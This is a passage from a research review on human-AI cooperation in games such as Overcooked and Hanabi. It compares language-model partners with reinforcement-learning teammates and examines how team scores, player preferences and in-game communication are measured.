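The learned policies' perfect score shows how well they were adapted to each other. Several structures can satisfy both pictures, so the two policies could converge on one structure and one order for building it. A person might start with a different piece or aim for a different structure, and the policy then has to continue from an arrangement that may never have come up in training.

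The policies may also have developed a private code, like those Gessler and colleagues found in OvercookedV2. Each had to infer what the other's picture required from the structure alone. Two policies that train together could, for example, come to use the position of the first piece as a signal. A person wouldn't know the signal and would send false ones by accident. Mangalindan and colleagues didn't check for such codes.

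The learned policy also had little chance to recover from a misunderstanding. Its inputs were the current structure, the unused pieces, its own view and its own picture, with no speech or record of earlier moves. If the robot places the red piece and the person removes it because it spoils their view, the structure and the unused pieces return to how they were before the robot's move. The policy then has no information that would lead it to choose differently, so it may put the red piece back. The language model versions kept a record of the moves, and the person could tell them to leave the red piece out.

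The mixed pairs are the best evidence that the policy itself was hard to work with. They failed all ten times, even though there was no person to lose patience. The planner's weakness alone can't easily explain this, because the planner did better with another weak planner than with the stronger learned policy.

Mangalindan and colleagues could also have trained a second pair of policies and swapped partners between the pairs before recruiting anyone. A low score would have shown that the policy worked only with its training partner.

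The table also shows how much the people contributed. Two language model planners averaged 12 steps, but a person and a planner needed only about five or six. The participants were probably better builders than the planner, and they could direct it through conversation. The language model partner was easier to work with, but that doesn't mean it was the more skilled builder.

### Unequal access to talk

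In both studies, people could talk to the language model partner but not to the reinforcement-learning partner. Each result therefore compares a partner people could instruct with one they could understand only by watching its moves.

Team scores are a fair way to choose between two complete systems, because the ability to talk is one of the reasons to use a language model. But they are a poor test of which partner plays better, because a learned teammate can benefit from shared information too. In Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh's participants did much better with a learned partner when they had read the instruction used to train it.

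The imbalance probably matters more in the construction task, where each player has information the other needs. In most Overcooked kitchens, both players can see everything, and people scored about as well with silent teammates as with HAPLAN in the first round.

The quality of the learned partner matters as well. HAPLAN was compared with three teammates that had practised with varied partners, and its final lead was 7%. The construction robot was compared with a policy trained only by self-play, and the gap was far larger. The tasks are too different to separate the effect of training from that of communication, but the construction result is no reason to expect a policy that has practised with many partners to fail in the same way.

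### Studies that come close

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* tested an agent that plays silently from rules GPT-4o wrote in advance, so the study could have removed the difference in talk. The researchers recruited 20 volunteers, nearly all new to Overcooked. After at least five practice rounds, each volunteer played two games with each partner, one from each starting position.

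The study presents its human scores only as box plots, and its discussion of them covers just the full agent and two reduced versions of it. It gives no average for people playing with a learned teammate, so readers can't tell whether people scored higher with that or with the language model agent. The study does show that the agent benefits from predicting what a person will do. The full version, which bases its moves partly on that prediction, had the highest average of the three with people in all five kitchens. When the partner was a program, a version that made the prediction but didn't use it directly often did slightly better. In Asymmetric Advantages, that version averaged 283 points from the first position, compared with 275 for the full agent.

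The researchers left ProAgent out of the human test because it responded too slowly for live play. Slow responses are probably one reason direct comparisons are rare.

The agent in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) may face the same problem. For each possible move, it simulates several ways the game might continue. One language model predicts what the partner will do, and another predicts how the kitchen will change and how many points the team will earn. The agent then makes the move with the best predicted result. With models of fewer than 10 billion parameters, it generally scored higher than both learned teammates and other language model agents when paired with human proxies and unfamiliar programs. It also improved with more computing time per decision, but a person in a live kitchen would have to wait during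 that time.

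## Asking people which partner they prefer

A team score doesn't show whether the player would want the same partner again. Researchers have to ask, and how they ask affects the answer.

### Ways to ask

#### Agreement scales

The most common method is to show players a statement and ask how strongly they agree. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, players rated 12 statements from 1 to 7 after every game. Some were positive, such as "I understand the agent's intentions", and some negative, such as "I do not trust the agent", so a player who agreed with everything would contradict themselves.

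Players can rate a partner without having met any other. But some people give higher ratings than others, and the result of the game can affect their answers. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won a game with an AI teammate rated the team's cohesion at 2.82 on average, while those who lost or drew rated it at 1.94. The partner may have played worse in the games that weren't won, or the result may have made people remember it less favourably. With only 21 games, the difference could also be due to chance.

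#### Rankings and the Borda count

In a ranking, each player puts all the partners in order after the last game. Researchers often combine the rankings with a Borda count. With three partners, this gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third. Zhang and colleagues used this method.

Suppose ten people rank partners A, B and C:

| Number of people | First place (3 points) | Second place (2 points) | Third place (1 point) |
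|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | B | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |

A gets 22 points, B gets 24 and C gets 14, so B wins even though six of the ten people would rather play with A. That may be the right result for a researcher who wants a partner that nobody dislikes, but the totals don't show that some people love A and others strongly dislike it.

The winner also depends on C, which nobody ranked first. If the same people rank only A and B, with two points for first place and one for second, A wins by 16 points to 14. Adding a weak partner can therefore change which of the stronger ones wins. When totals are close, a few people can also change the order, which may be why the simpler version of DPT-Agent overtook the full version on one map. Reporting how many people put each partner in each place avoids much of these problems.

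Rankings don't show how much better one partner seemed than the next, or whether the player wanted a partner at all. The questionnaire for a planned study in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) covers both. Players will rank four agents, rate how different they seemed, and rate how much the best and worst ones helped or harmed their score. They will also say whether they would rather play alone.

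#### Forced choice

In a forced choice, the player picks one of two partners, ideally just after playing with both. The question is easy to answer, and it doesn't matter whether the player tends to give high or low ratings. But players who see no difference still have to pick one. The number of pairs also grows quickly as partners are added, from one pair for two partners to ten for five.

#### Choosing the next partner

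Players can say they like a partner out of politeness, or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to hear. They have more reason to answer honestly if their answer decides whom they play with next.

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 301 people each play one round with one of four learned agents. Each person then chose whether to play the last round with the same agent or alone. In the game, two players collect coins of two colours. A player gains from any coin, but taking one of the other player's colour makes that player worse off. The researchers trained some agents to value the other player's reward and others to value only their own. They also made some agents clumsy by replacing half their moves with random ones.

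People's impressions of how warm and competent the agent was predicted their choice better than the scores did. Each extra point of warmth on a five-point scale roughly doubled the odds that a person would stay with the agent, while competence made no clear difference. In two earlier experiments, 200 other people only stated their preferences, and impressions also predicted those better than scores did. Stated preferences therefore seem worth collecting, though the experiments can't show whether a person's stated preference would match their actual choice.

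Warmth may matter less in Overcooked and Hanabi than in the coin game, where an agent can be selfish. One coin game player wrote of feeling "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent. Partners in Overcooked and Hanabi share every point, so a bad partner is usually clumsy or hard to understand rather than selfish.

### Preference and score in Hanabi

The 2021 Hanabi study is the best-known case of people preferring a partner that didn't score better. Its 29 participants played three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with Other-Play, a learned agent whose training was meant to prevent private codes. They then answered eight questions comparing the two.

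People favored SmartBot on seven of the questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood, and even which was the better Hanabi player. Three people reached 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with Other-Play. All three gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, although they scored 20 to 35 fewer points with it over three games.

The eighth question asked which agent caused more mental workload, and the answers were split. Some players' comments suggest that Other-Play was less work because they had given up on it, so a low workload rating doesn't always mean that players liked the agent. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one player said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is."

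Scores with the two agents didn't differ significantly, so people's strong preference for SmartBot didn't come from a clear advantage in points. People may still have done somewhat better with one agent than the other. An experiment with 29 people could easily miss a modest difference, especially when individual results varied so widely. One person's totals with the two agents were 57 points apart.

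The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the other 10 did, while both groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Experienced players rely on recognising familiar situations, which helps them less when an agent has unfamiliar habits. For example, some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to signal that they will discard their fifth card.

#### A larger study

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of eight agents with 241 people, each of whom played four games with one agent and four with another. Agents trained with off-belief learning, which discourages private codes, received some of the highest ratings, so the dislike found in 2021 does not extend to all learned partners. Other-Play again did poorly, but this time its ratings were similar to SmartBot's.

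The researchers added up six ratings of each agent to get a teamwork rating, then checked which measures predicted it. The table gives correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. One of the eight agents chose its moves at random, so the last column leaves it out.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
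| Agent's score with its own copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Agent's score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of the agent's actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How closely one player's action is tied to the other's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the agent discards a card it should know is playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

The final score is a weak predictor of teamwork ratings, accounting for only about 4% of their variation when the random agent is excluded. Several other measures do better, but which ones depends heavily on whether the random agent is included. Most of them also have only one value per agent, so with seven agents left after excluding the random one, any trait that the popular agents happen to share will look important. Siu and colleagues also fitted the strongest predictor with a curve instead of a straight line, which gave it a further advantage.

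People could press a button when the agent's last move seemed questionable, which gives better evidence of what annoyed them. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% came after the agent played a card that was unplayable according to the information it had. People noticed these mistakes, although agents other than the random one rarely made them in games with other AI players.

#### When score and preference agree

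People tend to prefer the higher-scoring partner when the difference in score is large. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, 48 of 66 people ranked the highest-scoring teammate first, which led both of the others by more than 100 points. Ten people ranked the lowest-scoring teammate first, and eight ranked the middle one first.

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, found a similar pattern in Overcooked. They asked 59 people to choose between a plain self-play teammate and one trained with varied behaviour. The second teammate scored higher in four of the five standard kitchens, and most people preferred it there. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, it had no advantage in score or preference.

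A player can easily notice several extra soups, but probably not half a soup. When the difference in score is small, other qualities can therefore have more influence on which partner the player prefers. Even a large difference doesn't always decide the preference, as the three Hanabi players with 24-point games show.

### Tested questionnaires

Many researchers write their own questions, so a 5 for "teamwork" in one study may not mean the same as a 5 in another. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two questionnaires, tested with 409 people. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as whether it made its aims clear. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each on the team as a whole, the player's own contribution and the partner's.

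Using several related statements reduces the effect of misreading any one of them and lets researchers find statements that don't work. Attig and colleagues dropped a fifteenth cooperativity statement, about whether the partner realised that the two players had different approaches, because people were unsure how to answer it and their answers fitted poorly with their answers to the other statements.

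The questionnaires also have versions for human partners, so ratings of agents can be compared with ratings of people. In one of the three studies, 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. They answered on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Rating | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
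| Team as a whole | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Partner's contribution | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Player's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The rule-based agent's ratings came surprisingly close to the human partner's. The learned agent had trained with only one partner, so its low ratings are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. Participants found out whether their partner was human before they filled in the questionnaire, so their attitudes to AI may have affected the comparison with the human partner.

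The last row shows why it is useful to test a questionnaire. Players rated their own contribution about the same whoever they played with, so the three statements about it reveal little about the partner. Including them raises the learned agent's overall teaming score to 3.3, although players rated the team and the partner's contribution much lower. Researchers comparing partners should report the ratings of the team, the partner's contribution and the player's own contribution separately.

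Even the cooperativity scale may partly measure people's general impression of the partner. Its scores correlated strongly with ratings of the partner's competence, which people gave in the same session. Attig and colleagues also haven't yet tested whether higher scores are associated with better play, so the scale can supplement the team score but not replace it.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) used ratings of a human teammate as a reference in three-player games. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) introduced a questionnaire of 13 statements about whether an AI system seems to understand and act on a person's values. That questionnaire wasn't designed for games, so statements about the shared task are probably a better choice for a study of partners in a cooking game.

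### What people reward

#### Consideration

The clearest evidence that people value a considerate partner comes from Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*. In their game, a person and an AI partner catch moving targets worth different numbers of points. The 287 participants each played with two of five agents and chose the one they preferred, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15. All five agents planned their moves with a hand-written search program, so none was a language model agent or a reinforcement-learning teammate.

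| Agent | How it played | Chosen with few targets | Chosen with many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Went for the best targets, including the person's | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Left the person's chosen target alone | 65% | 62% |
| Delay | As Omit, but waited before starting a plan | 50% | 54% |
| Divide | As Omit, but stayed in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, but preferred low-value targets | 67% | 44% |

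The Ignorant agent was clearly the least popular, although its teams had the highest average score when targets were scarce. The Omit agent's teams scored nearly as high, so being considerate lowered scores only a little. When there were many targets, the Omit agent's teams scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

People were less likely to choose an agent when its score was very different from their own, and they minded falling behind it more than getting ahead. When targets were scarce, people also disliked agents that took targets the person was already chasing. Neither the person's score nor the agent's had a clear effect by itself. A very capable partner might therefore be unpopular if it leaves the person with nothing useful to do.

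#### Visible effort

People don't want a partner that holds back too much, either. The Bottom-Feeder agent was popular when there were few targets, because it left the valuable ones to the person. When there were many targets, chasing the low-value ones obviously wasted time. People then rated it the least competent of the five agents, and its share of choices fell from 67% to 44%.

This suggests that people want to see a partner doing useful work, but the evidence is indirect. Mayer and colleagues changed how the agents chose their targets, which affected both how much they helped and how hard they seemed to be trying. To isolate the effect of visible effort, researchers would need to compare two partners that help equally but differ in how easy their work is to see.

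#### Predictability and control

During training, McDonald and Gonzalez's varied teammate received extra rewards or penalties for certain jobs, such as putting onions in a pot. The size of these rewards and penalties changed from game to game, and the teammate received the current values as input. A single policy therefore learned many styles of play, and after training a person could select one by setting each job to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage".

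In a second experiment, 116 people played three rounds with each of three versions of this teammate in each of two kitchens. They could choose the settings of one, could see but not change the settings of another, and couldn't see the settings of the third. They rated each version on a 21-step scale.

At the same score, showing people the fixed settings raised their rating of the partner's predictability by 1.8 steps but did not significantly change their ratings of its effectiveness or how enjoyable it was. Letting them choose the settings raised ratings of predictability by 2.1 steps, effectiveness by 1.6 and enjoyment by 1.4. The gains in effectiveness and enjoyment were about as large as those from delivering one more dish.

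People then chose a partner for a final round, which paid a bonus for each dish. In every kitchen, the researchers estimated that people were more likely than not to choose the adjustable version. But when a partner didn't seem to follow its settings, its ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment fell more if the player had chosen those settings.

In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better on average. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people gave up some points for a more predictable partner. People may also not have known which settings were best, since they had tried the controls in only three rounds per kitchen.

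#### Working together or side by side

A considerate partner may stay out of the way without helping with the person's task. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in Overcooked by counting hand-overs, where one chef's action depends on the other's. For example, one chef puts an onion on the counter and the other cooks it. A hand-over counted as constructive only if the object contributed to a delivered soup and wasn't just passed back and forth.

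One study recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with four learned teammates. In Forced Coordination, where the chefs have to cooperate, teams with more constructive hand-overs scored higher, with a correlation of 0.81. In Counter Circuit, where cooperation helps but isn't necessary, the correlation was only 0.19.

| Teammate in Counter Circuit | Average score | Constructive hand-overs per game | Human hand-overs the teammate ignored |
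|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% |
| Maximum-entropy training | 50 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 41 | 1.4 | 81% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% |

COLE is another method that trains a teammate with a varied set of partners. It had the highest score here, but it still ignored most of the objects people put down for it. In Forced Coordination, the four teammates ignored only 37% to 41% of these objects.

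These percentages may overstate how uncooperative the teammates were, because any onion on a counter counted as an offer, including one that the person had put down just to free their hands. But in a test with a scripted chef that consistently passed onions across the counter, the Fictitious Co-Play and hidden-utility teammates ignored every onion, and their teams scored nothing.

Biswas and colleagues didn't ask people which teammate they preferred, so the study can't show how much ignored hand-overs bother players. It shows that in a kitchen where cooperation is optional, a team can score well even when the person's attempts to cooperate mostly fail. In early training experiments, the researchers added a reward for constructive hand-overs. The agents learned to make more of them and scored about as well as before, but people haven't yet played with these agents.

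### What a talking partner can add

None of these studies asked people to choose between a language model partner and a reinforcement-learning teammate. Hösch and colleagues came closest, but their participants played against the AI teams. The team directed by a language model received the highest average ratings for skill, coordination, enjoyment and human-likeness. The team that followed hand-written rules received the lowest ratings in every category, even though it beat people more often than the learned policy did. The top-rated team didn't chat with players, so any advantage came from how it played.

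The strongest argument for a talking partner is that it gives people more control. McDonald and Gonzalez's players adjusted their teammate through two settings with three positions each, chosen before the round. A player can ask a language model agent for almost anything at any time, including jobs its designers didn't anticipate. But people may also be more disappointed when the agent doesn't do what they asked, as players were when the adjustable teammate seemed to ignore its settings.

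A partner can make itself more predictable by announcing its next job and then doing it. A learned teammate can gain some of this predictability without speaking, either by playing consistently or by showing its settings on the screen. Showing the settings raised predictability almost as much as giving people control did.

Being considerate depends more on noticing what the person is doing than on speaking. The Omit agent never spoke, but it had access to the exact target the person had clicked. In Overcooked, an agent has to infer the person's plan from their movements, and a language model agent can also ask. Answering takes time, though, and a player carrying soup may prefer a partner that simply steps aside.

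Talk could make players' judgments of a partner's effort more accurate or less. A message such as "I've put the last onion in" draws attention to work the player might have missed, but a chatty partner could also get credit for work it hasn't done. Comparing ratings of the same partner with and without speech tests this better than comparing partners that also play differently.

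## Separating the effect of talk from the effect of play

A language model agent usually plays differently from a learned teammate and, unlike that teammate, talks. If people do better with it, as they did in both direct comparisons, either difference could be the reason.

To separate the effect of talk from the effect of play, researchers have to test the same agent with and without talk. Most studies of learned teammates leave talk out. *Beyond Partner Diversity*, for example, banned speech and advanced the game only after every player had chosen an action. Rules like these allow a fair comparison of how partners play, but they can't show what conversation would have added. The Hierarchical Language Agent study can't show this either, because every version of the agent could talk.

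A few studies have tested people with talk turned on and off. None included a reinforcement-learning teammate, so they measure what talk adds to a language model agent or a planning program. The benefit might be larger or smaller for a reinforcement-learning teammate.

### When a message is worth sending

A message can improve play only if it changes what somebody does. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, turned this idea into a formula for an assistant that helps a person with household tasks. The assistant estimates the person's plan, meaning the probability of each possible next action. It then works out how that plan would change if the person knew one more fact, such as where the plates are. The value of sharing the fact is

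*R* = KL(plan with the fact ‖ plan without it) − *C*

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two plans are identical and grows as they differ more. *C* is the penalty for speaking. Staying silent has a value of 0, so the assistant speaks only when its best message has a positive value. It values a question similarly, by how much the answer would change its own plan.

Suppose the plates are on the coffee table, and there is a one in four chance that the person will look there next. If the assistant tells them, they will certainly look there. The divergence is log 4, or about 1.4. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 for sending the message leaves a value of about 0.9, so the assistant sends it. If the person was already 90% likely to look there, the divergence is only about 0.1 and the message's value is about −0.4, so the assistant does not send it.

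By this reasoning, talk should help most when each player knows something the other can't see and both have time to read. It should hurt more than it helps when both players can see the whole game and it moves fast, because messages then add little information and distract from play. But even players who share a view may not know each other's plans. For example, a player can see that the other chef is holding lettuce without knowing which burger it is for.

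### Hidden information and time to read

#### CoELA

In *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) tested CoELA, an agent that used GPT-4 to plan and write messages, in a simulated home. A person and the agent did chores together, such as loading the dishwasher or putting groceries in the fridge. Neither could see into other rooms, so a message about where something was could save a long search. Sending a message took one step, and the pair had 250 steps to finish.

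Eight people completed 80 trials under four conditions: with CoELA, with a version of CoELA that couldn't send messages, with a planning program that sent template messages, and alone. The planning program chose its moves by simulating possible sequences of actions, not through learning, so this study doesn't compare language models with reinforcement learning.

People needed fewer steps with the talking CoELA than with the mute version or the planning program. Only the comparison with the mute version isolates the effect of talk, because the planning program also played differently.

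People also trusted the talking version more, rating it 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 for the mute one. The trust question also asked whether they would rather do the task alone, so the answers partly measure preference. Zhang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0003 for the difference. But each person rated several trials, and if the test treated those ratings as independent, it overstated how certain the result is.

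When CoELA worked with other AI agents, muting it made no significant difference. A test without people would therefore have missed most of the benefit of talk. One likely reason talk helped more with people is that they used the chat to organise the work. In one trial, a person reported their progress and suggested how to divide the rooms, and CoELA agreed and searched its share.

The researchers trained a reinforcement-learning system for a related task, carrying objects to a target location, but didn't test it with people. The system controlled both agents and delivered 15% of the objects, while a rule-based planner working alone delivered 50%.

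#### Useful messages and irrelevant ones

Ying and colleagues' own experiment also took place in a simulated home with hidden objects. Twelve people each completed five trials: one alone, one with a silent assistant, one with CoELA, one with GOMA, and one with an assistant that shared facts at random about objects the person hadn't seen.

GOMA saved people the most time and received the best ratings. The assistant that shared random facts did no better than the silent one, because people stopped paying attention to it. In an earlier simulation, it had done slightly better than the silent one, since a random fact was occasionally useful and the simulated person kept paying attention. Tests with simulated partners can therefore overestimate the value of irrelevant talk.

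People felt that GOMA understood their goal but CoELA didn't, although both inferred it by the same method. CoELA mostly reported progress on its own part of the task. GOMA mentioned things the person was looking for, which showed that it had inferred their goal. The study is small, with one trial per person and assistant, but it suggests that the content of an agent's messages matters as much as its ability to send them.

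Ying and colleagues also tested GOMA in a version of Overcooked where the chefs work in separate rooms and can't see each other. A program played the person, so this was a proxy test. An assistant that announced every finished job and regularly asked for updates had a total cost of 72, compared with 65 for a silent assistant and 58 for GOMA. The total counted each message, the length of the game and a penalty for cold food, so the talkative assistant's messages added directly to its total.

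#### Gnomes at Night

*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) reports the largest test of the effect of talk. It used Gnomes at Night, a board game in which two players take turns moving one shared piece through a maze. Each player sees different walls and only one sees the treasure, so neither can plan the whole route alone. Taking turns gives both players time to read messages.

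Each of the 150 participants played five rounds with another person, a talking agent or a mute agent. Both agents used the same planning program, which ran 100 simulations before each move. In the talking version, GPT-3.5 turned each human message into one of nine labels, such as "left", "reject" or "inquiry". If the person refused a suggested move, the agent stopped planning routes that relied on it. If two moves looked equally good, the agent chose the one the person had asked for.

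Talk therefore also improved the agent's moves by giving it information that the mute agent never received. Both agents used the same planning program, so this improvement is still an effect of talk.

Teams with the talking agent reached the treasure in fewer turns than teams with the mute agent in four of the five rounds, and the overall difference was significant (p < 0.05). They took about the same time or less in four rounds, even though they had to write messages. The reported statistics imply that Chen and colleagues counted 630 rounds as separate observations, but each team played five of them, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

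The exception was the fifth round, where a long wall forced the players to plan a detour. The talking agent could discuss only one step at a time, and teams with it did no better than teams with the mute version. Human pairs, who could discuss the whole route, did far better than both.

The talking agent also communicated inefficiently, averaging about 18 messages per round. Its human partner sent about nine, while players in human pairs sent about seven each. In a separate test on conversations between people, GPT-3.5 chose the right label only 74% of the time. Talk helped despite these mistakes, probably because information about walls was so valuable.

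### A shared view and little time to read

#### The 2024 shared-kitchen study

*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of talk in a game with a shared view and constant time pressure. A person and an AI chef made burgers in a kitchen based on Counter Circuit. The AI chef ran on GPT-4o-mini and was built much like DPT-Agent, so it could keep moving while the model was processing.

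The four groups of participants differed in who could send messages: both the person and the agent, only the agent, only the person, or neither. Everyone played three games with a version of the agent that tried to infer the person's habits and plans, and three with a version that didn't. Of the 80 people recruited, 68 provided valid data, with 16 to 18 in each group.

The table gives the average of each person's best score out of three games.

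| Who could send messages | Agent without partner modelling | Agent with partner modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The silent group scored highest and the group with two-way messages scored lowest. The effect of communication was statistically significant, but the gap between those two groups was only 13 to 16 points, less than a typical burger is worth.

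Some of that gap may come from differences between the groups. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, so the group where only the person could send them was almost silent. With the partner-modelling agent, that group still scored 12 points less than the fully silent group. Rarely used message buttons seem unlikely to lower scores that much, so chance differences between small groups may be nearly as large as the apparent drop in score from talk.

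The agent's messages more plausibly hurt performance. Teams in which both the person and the agent could send messages had 0.77 more failures per game, such as missed orders and fires, than teams in which only the person could. People in both groups rarely sent messages, so the main difference was that one group had messages to read.

Participants' written answers also suggest that talk added to their workload. Those who could send messages said that doing so was extra work and hurt their performance. They moved the chef with the keyboard but had to click on messages with the mouse, so a voice interface might have been less of a burden. Most people who received messages found it hard to pay attention to them and watched what the agent did instead. Some found the messages helpful for avoiding jobs the agent was already doing, while others complained that the agent's messages didn't match its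 actions.

Partner modelling had no significant effect on scores with human partners, although it had raised the average from 116 to 136 in a test with a rule-based partner. People may have adapted to the simpler agent in ways that the rule-based partner couldn't.

Participants agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" after playing with the partner-modelling version, by about a third of a standard deviation. This was true in every group, including the silent one, so the feeling came at least partly from how the agent played. In the two groups that could send messages, people also found the game easier with this version, although they scored no better.

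#### How much talk people need

A study from a different team than the one behind the Hierarchical Language Agent varied the amount of talk. Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, built one Overcooked agent with four settings:

- *Inactive:* the agent never spoke.
- *Passive:* it responded only when the person asked for something.
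- *Active:* it also suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds.
- *Superactive:* it gave the person instructions for every small job.

Sixteen people played a 60-second round with each setting on an easy, a medium and a hard map, for 192 rounds in all. A correct soup earned 53 points, and an incomplete or incorrect one earned part of that.

On the easy map, the passive setting did best, with an average of 83.6 points, or about one and a half soups. The two more talkative settings, active and superactive, did worse, perhaps because people had to deal with advice they didn't need. On the medium map, the superactive setting scored higher than the passive one. On the hard map, the active setting did best, and both talkative settings beat the passive and inactive ones.

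These results seem to conflict with the idea that talk is a burden when both players can see the whole kitchen, but the game paused while the person and the agent discussed strategy, so talking didn't use up playing time. The harder maps also required more planning, since they had more dead ends and the hard map had recipes with several ingredients. Even when both players can see everything, one can suggest a good plan that the other hasn't thought of.

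The scores on the harder maps should be read with caution, because teams averaged only about 31 points on the medium map and 27 on the hard one, each worth roughly half a soup. The description of the results also gives the passive setting's average on the easy map as 83.6 in one place and close to 40 in another. The higher figure fits better with the overall average for that map, and the lower one may belong to the inactive setting.

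People sometimes preferred settings in which they scored lower. On the easy map, more than half chose the inactive agent, although it had the lowest scores. In another comparison, apparently on the medium map, 56% chose the passive agent and nobody chose the superactive one, although it had scored almost twice as much as the passive one. Yet ratings of trust and intelligence rose steadily with the amount of talk. Since all four settings used the same underlying agent, changing only how much it talks can move score, preference and trust in different directions.

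One participant wrote that the agent was "not as smart as me" on the hard map. Liu and colleagues suggest that people there had to consider frequent advice that wasn't good enough to be worth the effort. This may explain why the superactive setting did worse than the active one.

No study here varied hidden information and speed of play separately with the same agent. The account of when talk helps therefore rests on comparing games that also differ in their rules, interfaces and language models. This account fits the household and maze results well, but it fits the kitchen results only if the pause in the adaptive-support study made a difference. Running the same game without the pause could test that.

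### Talking before the game starts

Players can also avoid having to read during play by talking beforehand, as they did with HAPLAN. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) suggests that a short conversation may be enough for some tasks. Its participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot. In this game, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. One exchange of messages before play raised cooperation from 49% to 84%. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point.

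Players in Overcooked need a plan rather than persuasion to cooperate. They may need to revise that plan after trying it, which fits the way HAPLAN's lead grew over three rounds.

Advance explanations can also help with a learned teammate, as in Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi study, but they have to accurately describe how the agent plays. In a test without people, Hu and Sadigh used a language model to push the choices of an ordinary, already trained agent towards an instruction. The agent got worse at playing with a copy of itself and barely improved with a partner trained on that instruction.

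The value of talk may also depend on a person's experience with language models. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), groups solved puzzles with a robot controlled by a language model. People who had used language models before solved the first two puzzles faster, but only when the robot waited to be addressed. Experienced users may know how to get good answers from a language model, and a robot that joins the conversation uninvited may make that skill less useful. The researchers didn't control who had experience, though, so other differences between participants could explain the result.

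### Silent moves also communicate

Muting a partner removes its words, but the person can still learn from its actions. In the shared-kitchen study, people relied mainly on the agent's actions to work out what it would do next. Talk may therefore help less when a partner's moves are easy to understand.

Hanabi can be used to measure this kind of communication, because the choice of a hint can reveal more than its literal content. *The Convention Gap* measures how much less often players fail than would be expected from the literal content of the hints alone.

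For each card that somebody played, the researchers calculated the probability that it would fail, based only on the literal hints and the cards the player could see. They then averaged these probabilities and compared the result with what happened:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

In one of their examples, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and numbered from 2 to 5. The team next needs the red 2 and the blue 4. After the player rules out the cards already on view, eight cards remain possible, and three of them, one red 2 and two blue 4s, are playable. The predicted probability of failure is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. If players succeed with such cards much more often than 37.5% of the time, something beyond the literal hints is probably helping them.

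The researchers applied this to 425 online games between people, 2,035 games between a person and an AI partner, and 4,900 simulated games between AI agents. All the AI agents in the table followed hand-written rules. The gaps are in percentage points and come from unrounded figures.

| Who played the cards | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
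| People with any AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| People with the AI partner Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with the AI partner Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with the AI partner Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| AI agents in AI pairs | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

Human pairs often played cards that looked risky from the hints alone, and they were usually right. Choosing the card with the lowest literal risk on each of those turns would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the players' actual choices did.

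People could also interpret some AI partners much better than others. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer just gives informative hints. People took similar risks with all three but failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different partners, so it didn't come only from stronger players being paired with better partners.

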